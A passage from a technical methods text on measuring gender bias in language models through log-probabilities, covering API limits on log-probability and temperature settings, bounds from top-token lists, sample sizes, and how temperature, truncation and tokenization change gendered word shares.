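Other software may behave differently, including Hugging Face's text-generation function and llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Testing the software directly is more reliable than trusting a setting's name, because the setting's meaning can change between versions, as it did for vLLM's "logprobs".

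### The two-temperature test

The test is to send one prompt at two temperatures and compare the returned values:

1. Switch off truncation and penalties, and send the prompt several times at T = 1. The spread of the values is the run-to-run noise.
2. Send the same prompt several times at T = 2.
3. At each temperature, subtract one token's log-probability from another's, using only the first token position of the answer.

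If the program returns raw values, the difference stays the same apart from noise. If it returns processed values, the difference at T = 2 is half as large. In the invented example, the log-odds of "she" against "he" would go from -1.10 to -0.55.

The two tokens should have clearly different probabilities, because halving a difference near zero barely changes it. Only the first generated position is suitable, because later positions depend on the tokens already sampled, which may differ between requests. T = 0 is a poor choice for either setting because many programs treat it as a special case.

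Changing the temperature can't show whether the values include truncation. To test this, the researcher can keep T = 1 and lower top-p to 0.5. In the example, processed values would then exclude "she", while raw values would not change.

The test also fails if the service ignores the temperature setting, because the log-probabilities would then match at both temperatures whether they were raw or processed. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to different companies' models, warns that requests to Claude Opus 4.7 can include a temperature but that it has no effect. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor similarly questioned whether GPT-5.1 and later models used the temperature they accepted.

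Sampling can settle this doubt. In the example, "he" should fall from 60% of the sampled tokens at T = 1 to 39% at T = 2, and a hundred samples at each temperature would usually be enough to show the drop. If the frequencies don't change, identical log-probabilities don't show whether temperature would alter them.

### Noise and rounding

Jackmin801 compared token probabilities from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model run in vLLM and in Transformers. They differed by 0.0056 on average and by 0.089 at most. For one token, " not", the programs gave 0.512 and 0.548. One contributor attributed the differences mainly to small numerical errors that build up over many matrix multiplications. A test prompt and its matched control should therefore always run in the same program.

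Commercial services can be noisier. In *Logprobs inconsistent between runs for 4o*, a developer reported that identical yes-or-no requests to GPT-4o returned very different log-probabilities, even at a temperature of 0, while GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did not show the problem. A temperature of 0 removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but it does not remove small differences in the logits. The thread gives no figures, so researchers have to measure the noise for their own model and prompt by repeating some requests.

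Rounding also limits precision. The sample outputs in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, list the log-probabilities of competing tokens, and the gaps between them are all multiples of 0.125. In one case two tokens tie exactly, at 49.25% each. The service probably rounded the logits, since 0.125 is the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. Near an even split, a step of 0.125 moves the female share by about 3 percentage points. A single reading can't detect a leaning smaller than that, but an average over many prompts can.

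### What commercial services still allow

Users of a commercial service see only the data returned by its API, the interface through which programs send requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each withdrawn some of the access this measurement needs.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top-p and the log-probability settings as unsupported for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and tells developers to omit them. Some older OpenAI models return log-probabilities, but support is incomplete. In tests developers posted to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for up to five likely tokens. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the sampled token's log-probability but gave a server error when developers requested two or more likely tokens. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. OpenAI may have changed this since,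 so any larger study should begin with a short trial.

Anthropic has removed the sampling settings from its recent Claude models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. According to the guide, the removal came before Claude Opus 4.8, which fits OpenRouter's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced the change. The guide's list of baseline settings has no option for log-probabilities.

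Google offered log-probabilities for a short time and then withdrew them from newer models. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. It returned log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug, and was told that the service was working as intended and "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

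Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, according to Google's guide to the two models, which adds that future model generations will return an error if they are set. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says that this later model ignores them too. The two-temperature test is therefore useless on these models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities when J_Kvt tried it, but few new researchers can use it. Since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Those users also need Google's older interface, because the newer one has no option to return log-probabilities. When LossFunctionary asked why in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was again that Google intended this.

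Two further restrictions would complicate a probe even if these services returned log-probabilities. The first is that developers can't switch off Claude Fable 5.2's ability to write out reasoning before it answers, so the first token after the prompt may belong to the reasoning. The probability of "she" in the answer would then depend on the reasoning the model sampled.

The second concerns prefilling, which is writing the start of the model's answer for it to continue. Prefilling "The engineer said that" would turn a chat model into a sentence completer, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini models from 3.6 Flash onward reject such requests. Asking for a completion in the prompt is a weaker substitute. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, GPT-4o mini had to complete "My least favorite TV show". It gave a probability of 49.25% to "is", which continues the sentence, and 49.25% to "My",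 which restarts it. A pronoun probe could lose half its probability in the same way, because the pronoun comes several tokens later in the restarted sentence.

Researchers can get log-probabilities that temperature has not altered only from open-weight models and a shrinking group of older commercial ones. For the newest closed models, they can only count words in sampled answers, at a temperature and truncation that the company chooses and may not disclose. The female share in those answers, say 25%, may differ from the share in the model's own probabilities.

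### When a service returns only the top tokens

Services that do return log-probabilities usually give them only for the sampled token and a few of the most likely ones. *Using logprobs* gave OpenAI's limit as five, and a contributor to *Logprobs inconsistent between runs for 4o* later gave it as 20. A gendered word can easily fall outside such a list, especially since variants of one word take up several places. In one of OpenAI's examples, the top two tokens both print as "Technology".

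A missing word has a probability somewhere between zero and an upper bound. Suppose an invented model returns these five tokens after "The mechanic said that":

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| he | 0.90 |
| the | 0.04 |
| they | 0.02 |
| it | 0.01 |
| a | 0.01 |

"She" can't be more probable than the last token on the list, so its probability is at most 0.01. The log-odds of "she" against "he" are then at most ln(0.01/0.90) = -4.50, and the female share is at most 1.1%. If the female set has three words and all are missing, their combined probability is at most 0.02, because the five listed tokens have a total probability of 0.98. This is a tighter limit than the 0.03 from adding the three words' separate bounds.

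When "she" is missing, a researcher can enter the upper bound on its probability and describe the result as the weakest male leaning consistent with the data. Entering zero would make the log-odds minus infinity and any average unusable. Leaving the prompt out would bias the average, because the prompts where "she" is missing tend to be those with the strongest male leaning. A researcher can also count how many prompts lean each way, since "he" is certainly more probable than "she" on these prompts.

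If a service returns only the sampled token's log-probability, the researcher can repeat the request until both "he" and "she" have been sampled, and record the log-probability of each. This takes about five requests on average if their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The two-temperature test is still necessary, because the service may have processed these values.

Developers once had a way around the limit. Some APIs let them add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token they chose. Adding the same large bias to "he" and "she" pushed both into the list of top tokens and left the difference between their logits unchanged, so the log-odds were still correct. The original probabilities required a correction:

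p = p′e⁻ᵇ / (S′e⁻ᵇ + 1 - S′)

Here b is the bias, p′ is the token's returned probability, and S′ is the sum of the returned probabilities of all the biased tokens. If the true probability of "she" after the mechanic prompt were 0.005, a bias of 5 on both pronouns would make the service return about 0.0055 for "she" and 0.994 for "he". The log-odds of "she" against "he" would be -5.19 with or without the bias, and the formula would convert 0.0055 back to 0.005.

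A developer could recover the probabilities of the whole vocabulary by repeating this with different tokens. This took 20,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at five tokens per request. The method stopped working when OpenAI changed its API to return log-probabilities computed before the bias is applied. The bias still affects which token the service samples, but it no longer brings a rare token into the list of returned log-probabilities.

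### How many samples one reading replaces

Without log-probabilities, a researcher has to estimate the female share by sampling many answers and counting. The number of samples needed is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 - p) / d²

Here p is the true share, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a share of 25%, the formula gives:

| Margin of error | Samples needed |
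|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 70 |
| 5 percentage points | about 290 |
| 3 percentage points | about 800 |
| 1 percentage point | about 7,200 |

Only samples that contain one of the gendered words count. In the pronoun example, a fifth of the continuations begin with some other word, so 800 useful samples would take about 1,000 attempts. *SPAGBias* generated 30 samples for each kind of space. With that many, the margin of error for a 25% share would be about 15 percentage points.

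Comparing a test prompt with its control takes even more samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the female share from 25% to 28%, a researcher would need about 3,400 from each prompt.

Rare words are the hardest to measure by sampling. If a model writes a word once in 10,000 continuations on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 - 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 samples. One occurrence would still be too few to estimate the word's frequency well, whereas a forward pass gives its probability directly.

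The difference in cost grows with the number of prompts. Chen, West and Gonen's test with matched controls used 1,160 prompts, with one reading per prompt for each model. Sampling 800 answers to each prompt would instead require 928,000 answers per model. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges for reasoning as output. If, for illustration, each request used 50 input and 200 output tokens, 800 answers would cost $6.72 and the full set about $7,800.

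### Intervals over prompts

A probe has no sampling error for a given prompt, because the researcher reads the probability instead of estimating it from draws. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a job or a model, and other reasonable wordings of the prompt would have given different values. In OccuGender, switching from direct questions to anecdotes changed Mistral 7B's female share for female-dominated jobs by almost 19 points, far more than the usual numerical noise.

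A confidence interval should therefore reflect the variation between prompts. Suppose a researcher tests one job with eight wordings and gets these invented log-odds:

-1.6, -1.2, -0.9, -1.4, -0.3, -1.1, -0.7, -1.6

The mean is -1.10 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is 0.45. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 0.16. For eight values, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from -1.48 to -0.72. The mean corresponds to a female share of 25%, and the interval to shares from 19% to 33%.

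Numerical noise hardly affects this interval. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each reading would account for only about 1% of the variance among the eight values. Repeating the same request would therefore do little to narrow the interval, but adding new wordings would help.

The same reasoning applies when sampling is the only option. With the variation in this example, 800 samples from a single wording would estimate the job's log-odds with a standard error of about 0.46, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Splitting the 800 samples evenly across eight wordings would reduce the standard error to about 0.18.

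When each test prompt has a matched control, the researcher should first compute the shift within each wording and then calculate the interval from those shifts.

Readings for the same job tend to resemble each other, so treating OccuGender's 2,000 combinations (40 jobs in 50 prompts each) as independent observations would produce a confidence interval that is too narrow. For a claim about jobs in general, the researcher can average the readings across prompts for each job and compute the interval from the 40 averages, which accounts for the choice of jobs. If every job uses the same prompts, the researcher should also redraw the prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and recompute the result many times to see how much it depends on the choice of prompts.

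## How temperature changes the odds of the next sampled word

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds between any two tokens by T. The raw log-odds of "she" against "he" are thus enough to calculate how often a model will write one rather than the other at any temperature, without generating text. The rule doesn't hold for sets of words, so a model can favour the female set at one temperature and the male set at another.

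### The rule for two words

At temperature T, the softmax formula gives these probabilities for the two pronouns:

P(she at T) = exp(z_she / T) / Z

P(he at T) = exp(z_he / T) / Z

Here z_she and z_he are the logits, and Z is the sum of exp(z / T) over the whole vocabulary. Z is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

P(she at T) / P(he at T) = exp[(z_she - z_he) / T]

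The difference between the two logits equals the raw log-odds, so taking the logarithm gives the result:

log-odds at T = raw log-odds / T

odds at T = (raw odds)^(1/T)

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the calculation works as well with log-probabilities as with logits, because applying a temperature means raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) gives a short proof, in which the constant that separates logits from log-probabilities cancels.

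In the pronoun example, "he" has a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20, so the raw odds of "she" are 1 to 3. At T = 0.5 the odds are squared to 1 to 9, and the female share is 10%. At T = 2 the odds are the square root, 1 to 1.7, and the share is 37%. Greedy decoding never selects "she". The same rule applies in Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, where the odds of looking up the order rather than escalating the case are 3.2 at T = 1, 10 at T = 0.5 and 1.8 at T = 2.

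For other starting points, the rule gives these female shares:

| Raw female share | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 19% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% | 17% | 32% | 37% |
| 45% | 40% | 43% | 47% | 47% |

T is always positive, so dividing by it can't change the sign of the log-odds. A pair that leans male at T = 1 therefore leans male at every temperature. Its female share approaches 50% as T rises and 0% as T falls toward zero. An exact tie stays at 50% at every temperature above zero, but greedy decoding always picks the same one of the two words.

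Lowering the temperature has little visible effect on a pair that is already very one-sided, because a word with a 1% share can lose at most one percentage point. This may be why temperature mattered little for most models in *SPAGBias*, which asked whether men or women were more likely to be found in a given space. For five of the six models, the frequency of "men" differed on average by 6 percentage points or less between temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

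The raw log-probabilities are the same at every temperature. Developers typically apply temperature when a model generates text, not when they train it, as Pietsch (2026) notes in *Words as Difference Makers*, so sampling at T = 1 follows the probabilities that training produced. A study that mistakenly uses temperature-scaled values for a single pair will get the direction right but the size wrong. At T = 0.5, it will report twice the true log-odds and twice the true shift from a matched control.

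Temperature does not change which pronoun is more likely, so samples can show the direction of a commercial model's preference even when its temperature is undisclosed. If "she" makes up 37% of the pronouns in a large sample, the raw share could be 37% at T = 1 or 25% at T = 2, but the model leans male either way. This holds only if the pronoun is the first token sampled, because temperature would also affect any earlier words.

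### Why word sets can reverse

When several words count as female or male, the researcher has to apply the temperature to each word before adding:

1. Divide each word's raw log-probability by T.
2. Exponentiate the result to get the word's weight.
3. Add up the weights in each set.
4. Divide the female total by the female and male totals together.

The weights don't have to sum to 1, because the rescaling factor cancels in the last step. In the flower-shop example, where the prompt is "The person at the flower shop was a", they are:

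| | Raw probability (T = 1) | Weight at T = 0.5 | Weight at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.548 |
| boy | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.141 |
| woman | 0.22 | 0.0484 | 0.469 |
| girl | 0.16 | 0.0256 | 0.400 |
| Male total | 0.32 | 0.0904 | 0.689 |
| Female total | 0.38 | 0.0740 | 0.869 |
| Female share | 54% | 45% | 56% |

The same model therefore writes mostly female words at T = 1 and mostly male ones at T = 0.5. As the temperature decreases, the female share drops below 50% at about T = 0.67, to 32% at T = 0.3, and to zero under greedy decoding, which always selects "man". This happens because a low temperature favours the most probable single word, and the female probability is split between two words while nearly all the male probability is on one.

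Applying the rule for pairs to the set totals would give the wrong answer. The raw totals of 0.38 and 0.32 would become 0.144 and 0.102 at T = 0.5, for a female share of 59% instead of 45%. The correct formula has a second term:

set log-odds at T = raw set log-odds / T + ln(C_F / C_M)

C for a set is the sum of each word's share of the set's total probability, raised to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, C_M is 0.88 because "man" has 94% of the male probability, while C_F is 0.51 because "woman" and "girl" split the female probability 58 to 42. The first term is +0.34 and the second is -0.54, so the set log-odds are -0.20. If each set contained one word, both values of C would be 1 and the second term would be 0.

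Researchers encountered the greedy version of this problem in multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability. A test that selects the most probable answer can mark a model wrong because much of the correct answer's probability went to a synonym. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes a model that ranks the wrong answer, "puddle", above the correct one, "whirlpool bath", for this reason. It also states that the problem cannot occur if the words outside the list of answers have less total probability than the gap between the top two answers.

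Similar checks work for gendered words. If the most probable gendered word belongs to the set with the smaller total probability, as "man" does here, the model's leaning reverses at some temperature below 1. The leaning cannot reverse below 1 if a single word is more probable than the whole opposing set. For instance, if "man" had a probability of 0.40 and the female words totaled 0.38, the model would lean male at T = 1 and at every lower temperature.

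High temperatures cause a different distortion because they make all the words almost equally likely. In the flower-shop example, which has four words, the female share peaks at about 56% near T = 1.7 and then slowly returns to 50%. With three female tokens and two male ones, it would approach 60% whatever the model's raw probabilities. The number of tokens in each set can create or reverse a leaning at high temperatures, and counting both "She" and "she" adds to that number.

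A set-level leaning in sampled text therefore depends on both the model and the temperature. Two studies of the same model, one at T = 0.5 and one at T = 1, could reach opposite conclusions about the flower shop even if both counted correctly. If they publish the raw probability of every word, readers can calculate the share at both temperatures and see that the results are consistent.

### Averages and words of several tokens

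Averaging over prompts can also cause a reversal, even when each prompt has only one female and one male word. Suppose a model's female share is 40% for each of two jobs and 80% for a third. The average is 53% at T = 1, 52% at T = 0.5 and 41% at T = 0.2. Greedy decoding picks the male word for two of the three jobs, so the average falls to 33%. Mattei and Loureiro warn more generally that temperature has a predictable effect on the probabilities after each input but can have unexpected effects on proportions averaged over many inputs.

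Temperature doesn't change the sign of the average log-odds. For the three jobs, the log-odds are -0.41, -0.41 and 1.39, with a mean of 0.19. Dividing all three by the temperature T also divides their mean by T, so the mean stays positive even at temperatures where most of the sampled words are male.

The rule for pairs also fails when a word takes several tokens, because the program applies the temperature separately at each draw. Suppose the model gives "man" a raw probability of 0.30 and "non" 0.02, and after "non" it gives "binary" 0.50 and two other tokens 0.30 and 0.20. The raw odds of "nonbinary" against "man" are 0.01/0.30, so the rule predicts odds of 0.0011 at T = 0.5, the square of the raw odds. But the program draws "non" first, at odds of (0.02/0.30)², or 0.0044, against "man", and then draws "binary" with a probability of 0.66. The actual odds are therefore 0.0029, 2.6 times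 higher than the rule predicts. Predicting the frequency of such a word requires the probabilities of all the tokens that could follow its first part.

### Why high temperatures produce other words

The female share is calculated only from draws that produce a gendered word, and such draws become rarer at high temperatures. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) explains why with a simplified model that has 10 suitable tokens with high logits and 30,000 unsuitable ones with low logits. Each unsuitable token has a tiny probability, but raising the temperature increases that probability relative to those of the suitable tokens, and the total across 30,000 tokens becomes substantial.

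The same thing happens in the flower-shop example if the remaining 0.30 of probability is divided in a realistic way. Suppose ten sensible words, such as "florist" and "regular", have 0.029 each, and 30,000 unlikely tokens share the last 0.01 equally:

| Temperature | Four gendered words | Ten other sensible words | 30,000 unlikely tokens | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | almost 0% | 45% |
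| 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 26% | 40% | 56% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% | 56% |

The female share is nearly the same at T = 1.5 and T = 2, but the program writes a gendered word in a third of draws at T = 1.5 and one in 13 at T = 2. Collecting 800 gendered words would take about 1,100 draws at T = 1 and about 10,600 at T = 2. Most of the extra draws would begin with an unsuitable word.

*Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada et al., 2026) measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model responded to 500 creative-writing prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, and the researchers recorded the logits at every step. They took the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the raw probability and calculated how much those tokens held after temperature scaling. On average, the tokens held 100% at T = 0.3, 98% at T = 0.8 and 87% at T = 1.5. Covering 95% of the probability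 took about 131 tokens at T = 1.5, compared with about one at the lower temperatures.

The 87% probably understates the loss. Parupudi and colleagues calculated it from only about the 200 most probable tokens, but at T = 1.5 the sampled token was outside the top 200 at 88% of positions. But many of those positions came after text that was already incoherent, which makes improbable tokens even more likely. The first word after an ordinary prompt should be less affected.

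### What truncation adds

Truncation is meant to remove these unlikely tokens, but it can also remove gendered words. The program then multiplies the probabilities of the remaining tokens by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them still follow the 1/T rule.

In the divided flower-shop example, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps "man", "woman", "girl" and eight of the ten other sensible words. These eleven words account for 0.912 of the raw probability. "Boy" is less probable than any of them and is dropped. If the program truncates before it applies the temperature, "boy" can't appear at any temperature. "Man" is then the only male word left, so the female share rises from 54% to 56% at T = 1 and from 56% to 61% at T = 2.

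If the program applies the temperature first, "boy" can be sampled again at T = 2. The 14 sensible words together then hold only 16% of the probability, so top-p keeps thousands of unlikely tokens to reach 90%. The order of the two steps changes both the quality of the text and the female share, so readers can't predict either from a study that reports only "T = 2, top-p = 0.9".

Truncation can also eliminate one gender. In the earlier mechanic example, "he" had a probability of 0.90 and "she" 0.005. Without truncation, the program would write "she" once in 200 draws at T = 1. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, "he" alone reaches the threshold, so the program writes it every time. A higher temperature could make "she" possible again only if the program applied the temperature before top-p. Top-k with k = 5 would exclude "she" at every temperature, because five tokens are more probable.

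A thousand samples without a single "she" are therefore weak evidence that the model gives the word zero probability. The rule for pairs also doesn't cover truncation, which can turn a moderate preference for "he" into an absolute one. Truncation still can't make "she" more frequent than "he" if "he" is more probable.

Some programs change the odds in other ways. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The default sampler of one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps those with the highest probabilities, so it is less likely to keep the less probable pronoun after drawing it. The odds of the more probable pronoun are then the raw odds to the power 1/T, multiplied by a factor that Che and colleagues estimated at about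 2.3 for LLaDA. At T = 1, that factor would reduce the less probable pronoun's share from 40% to 22%. Ordinary models, which write one token after another, have no such factor.

### Recovering the raw odds

If a program returns processed values, a researcher can undo the effect of temperature by multiplying the log-odds of two tokens by T. At T = 0.7, the processed log-odds of "she" against "he" are -1.57, and -1.57 × 0.7 gives the raw value of -1.10. This also works after truncation if both words remain, but not if the program applied a repetition penalty or another adjustment that treats the two words differently.

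For word sets, the researcher has to do this word by word and add the results afterwards. Suppose a program returns these processed probabilities for the flower-shop prompt at T = 0.5. Each word is compared with "man", though any surviving word could serve as the reference:

| Word | Processed probability | Processed odds against "man" | Raw odds against "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.521 | 1 | 1 |
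| woman | 0.280 | 0.538 | 0.733 |
| girl | 0.148 | 0.284 | 0.533 |
| boy | 0.0023 | 0.0044 | 0.067 |

Multiplying log-odds by 0.5 is the same as taking the square root of the odds, which gives the last column. The female words add up to 1.267 and the male words to 1.067, so the raw log-odds are ln(1.267/1.067) = 0.17 and the female share is 54%, which is correct. Adding the processed probabilities before multiplying by 0.5 would give log-odds of -0.20, which would still be negative, at -0.10, after the multiplication. The researcher would then report a male leaning for a model whose raw probabilities lean female.

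No calculation can recover the odds of a word that truncation removed. The removed word's raw odds are at most those of the least probable word that truncation kept, as with a word missing from a list of top tokens.

Multiplying the log-odds by the temperature also works on frequencies counted in sampled text, if the temperature is known and the pronoun is the first sampled token. The sampling error in the log-odds is multiplied by the same factor. If "she" makes up 37% of the pronouns at T = 2, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the estimated share at T = 1 is about 25%, with a margin of about 5 points.

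Recovering a word's raw log-probability, rather than its odds against another word, requires the processed values of the whole vocabulary:

raw P(token i) = qᵢ^T / (q₁^T + q₂^T + … + qₙ^T)

Here qᵢ is the processed probability of token i, and n is the size of the vocabulary. A token's raw probability depends on both its processed probability and how the remaining processed probability is divided among the other tokens. Suppose "he" has a processed probability of 0.90 at T = 0.5. If a single other word has the remaining 0.10, the raw probability of "he" is 0.75. If ten words have 0.01 each, it is 0.49. A short list of top tokens is therefore enough to recover the odds between the words on it, but not the gendered words' share of the total probability. If truncation has set some tokens' probabilities to zero, even the complete list of processed probabilities isn't enough to recover that share.

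## How temperature changes gender in whole generated texts

The 1/T rule predicts how often a model writes "she" rather than "he" when the pronoun is the first word it samples. In a story, the pronoun usually comes after a name, a setting and other details that the model has also sampled. These details often determine the character's gender, and temperature changes how often each of them appears. The share of female characters can therefore rise, fall or stay the same as the temperature changes, whatever the rule predicts for the pronoun alone.

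### Earlier words

Take an invented model that writes stories about a surgeon. In 60% of stories its first word is "In", which leads to an opening in the operating theatre. In the other 40% it is "At", which leads to an opening at the surgeon's home. The surgeon's first pronoun is "she" in 45% of theatre stories and 80% of home stories. The female share over all stories is an average over the two openings:

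female share at T = P(theatre at T) × (female share after theatre at T) + P(home at T) × (female share after home at T)

At T = 1, this is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.59. At other temperatures, both the openings and the pronouns change:

| Temperature | Theatre openings | "She" after theatre | "She" after home | Female share of all stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | never reached | 0% |
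| 0.3 | 79% | 34% | 99% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 94% | 57% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 80% | 59% |
| 2 | 55% | 47% | 67% | 56% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the home stories more female but also rarer, and the overall female share falls from 59% to 57%. Applying the 1/T rule directly to the overall share would wrongly predict a rise to 67%. At T = 0.3, most of the surgeons are men.

A pronoun for one person can influence which gender a model gives another. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, gave five open models 360 sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", and asked them to choose a masculine or a feminine one. They then added a sentence before it, such as "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair". Here "she" refers to the technician,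 so the customer's gender is still unknown. All five models still tended to repeat the earlier pronoun's gender. In most of them, that pronoun predicted the choice better than anything else the researchers tested, including human ratings of how feminine each role is. In a story, calling a side character "she" could make the main character more likely to be female too.

Temperature can indirectly change a probe's result, even though it doesn't change the raw log-probabilities after a fixed prompt. If the model writes an opening and the researcher then reads the probabilities of "she" and "he" after it, temperature has already affected the text before the pronoun. In the surgeon example, the raw female share is 45% after the greedy opening, and averages 56% over openings sampled at T = 0.5, 59% at T = 1 and 61% at T = 2. The same problem arises when a model samples reasoning before its answer.

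The simplest remedy is to sample the openings once, save them and reuse them in every comparison. If they were sampled at T = 1 without truncation, the average reflects the model's own probabilities. For openings sampled at another temperature, the researcher can weight each one by its raw probability divided by its sampling probability. At T = 0.5, the weights are 0.87 for the theatre and 1.30 for the home, and they bring the average back to 59%. Weighting works best for short openings, because with long ones a few very large weights can dominate the average.

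### Names that take several tokens

As with "nonbinary", programs apply temperature to each token of a name separately. Suppose a model names a character "Tom", which is a single token, with a probability of 0.4, and starts the name with "El" with a probability of 0.6. After "El", it is equally likely to write "la", "ise" or "ena", so "Ella", "Elise" and "Elena" each have a probability of 0.2. "Tom" is twice as probable as any other name, but greedy decoding always writes a female name because "El" is more probable than "Tom" as the first token.

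With another tokenizer, each of the four names might be a single token. The two models would then give every name the same probability, but temperature would affect the names' genders in opposite ways:

| Temperature | Female share if "El" is a separate token | Female share if every name is one token |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 68% |

If the female names share their first token, their probabilities are added together when that token is drawn, and a low temperature favours them. If each name is a single token, the probability of a female name is split between tokens, as it was between "woman" and "girl" in the flower-shop example, and a low temperature favours "Tom". Comparing the names that two models choose at T = 0.5 therefore partly compares their tokenizers. At T = 1 without truncation, the tokenizer makes no difference if each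 whole name has the same probability in both models.

Real first tokens may also leave the gender open. "El" can begin "Elias" and "Elliot" as well, so the gender depends on a later draw.

### Why averages can hide the effect

Most studies average over many prompts, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model makes 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers female at T = 1, and that a single draw decides each character's gender. At T = 0.5 the shares are 94% and 6%, and under greedy decoding they are 100% and 0%. The average of the two shares is 50% in all three cases, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect of temperature, even though lowering it had strengthened the stereotypes.

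With less symmetrical prompts, the average does move, but not in a way that anyone could predict from the average alone:

| Raw female shares of the prompts | Average at T = 2 | Average at T = 1 | Average at T = 0.5 | Average under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55%, 55%, 55%, 5% | 44% | 42.5% | 45% | 75% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 1% | 70% | 74.5% | 75% | 75% |

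In the middle row, the model leans male on average at T = 1 but writes a woman for three of the four prompts under greedy decoding. The earlier example of three jobs showed the same kind of reversal.

The last row illustrates saturation. When nearly all of a model's prompts are already close to 0% or 100%, lowering the temperature from 1 barely changes the average. Raising it to 2 would show a larger effect, but few studies go that high.

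A study can detect both cancellation and saturation by reporting each prompt's share at each temperature. If it can report only one number, the average distance from 50% is more informative than the average share. For the nurses and engineers, that distance grows from 30 points at T = 1 to 44 points at T = 0.5.

### Experiments with one-word answers

*SPAGBias*, the study of men and women in 62 kinds of space, shows how much the choice of summary matters. In most models the frequency of the answer "men" changed little with temperature, but the study also computed an index of one-sidedness, which is 0 when a model answers "men" and "women" equally often and 1 when it always gives the same answer. On average this index rose from 0.74 at T = 1 to 0.98 at T = 0:

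| Model | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Phi-3 gave the same answer to each question every time at T = 1, so a lower temperature could not change its answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, the shares were already extreme, and in that range the index is very sensitive to small changes. For example, a rise in one answer's share from 96% to 99% raises the index from 0.76 to 0.92.

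DeepSeek's answers were the most balanced, so they had the most room to become one-sided. An index of 0.17 corresponds to a split of about 74% to 26%. If every space had that split, the 1/T rule would predict 89% to 11% at T = 0.5 and an index of 0.50, close to the 0.46 that the researchers measured. *SPAGBias* gives the same explanation. DeepSeek had looked the least biased at T = 1, but at T = 0 it was nearly as one-sided as the other models.

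A medical study found no overall effect at all. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 descriptions of patients in which the patient's sex was irrelevant to the initial diagnosis, and left the sex out. They told four models to answer "male" or "female", ten times per description at each of three temperatures. The female shares hardly changed:

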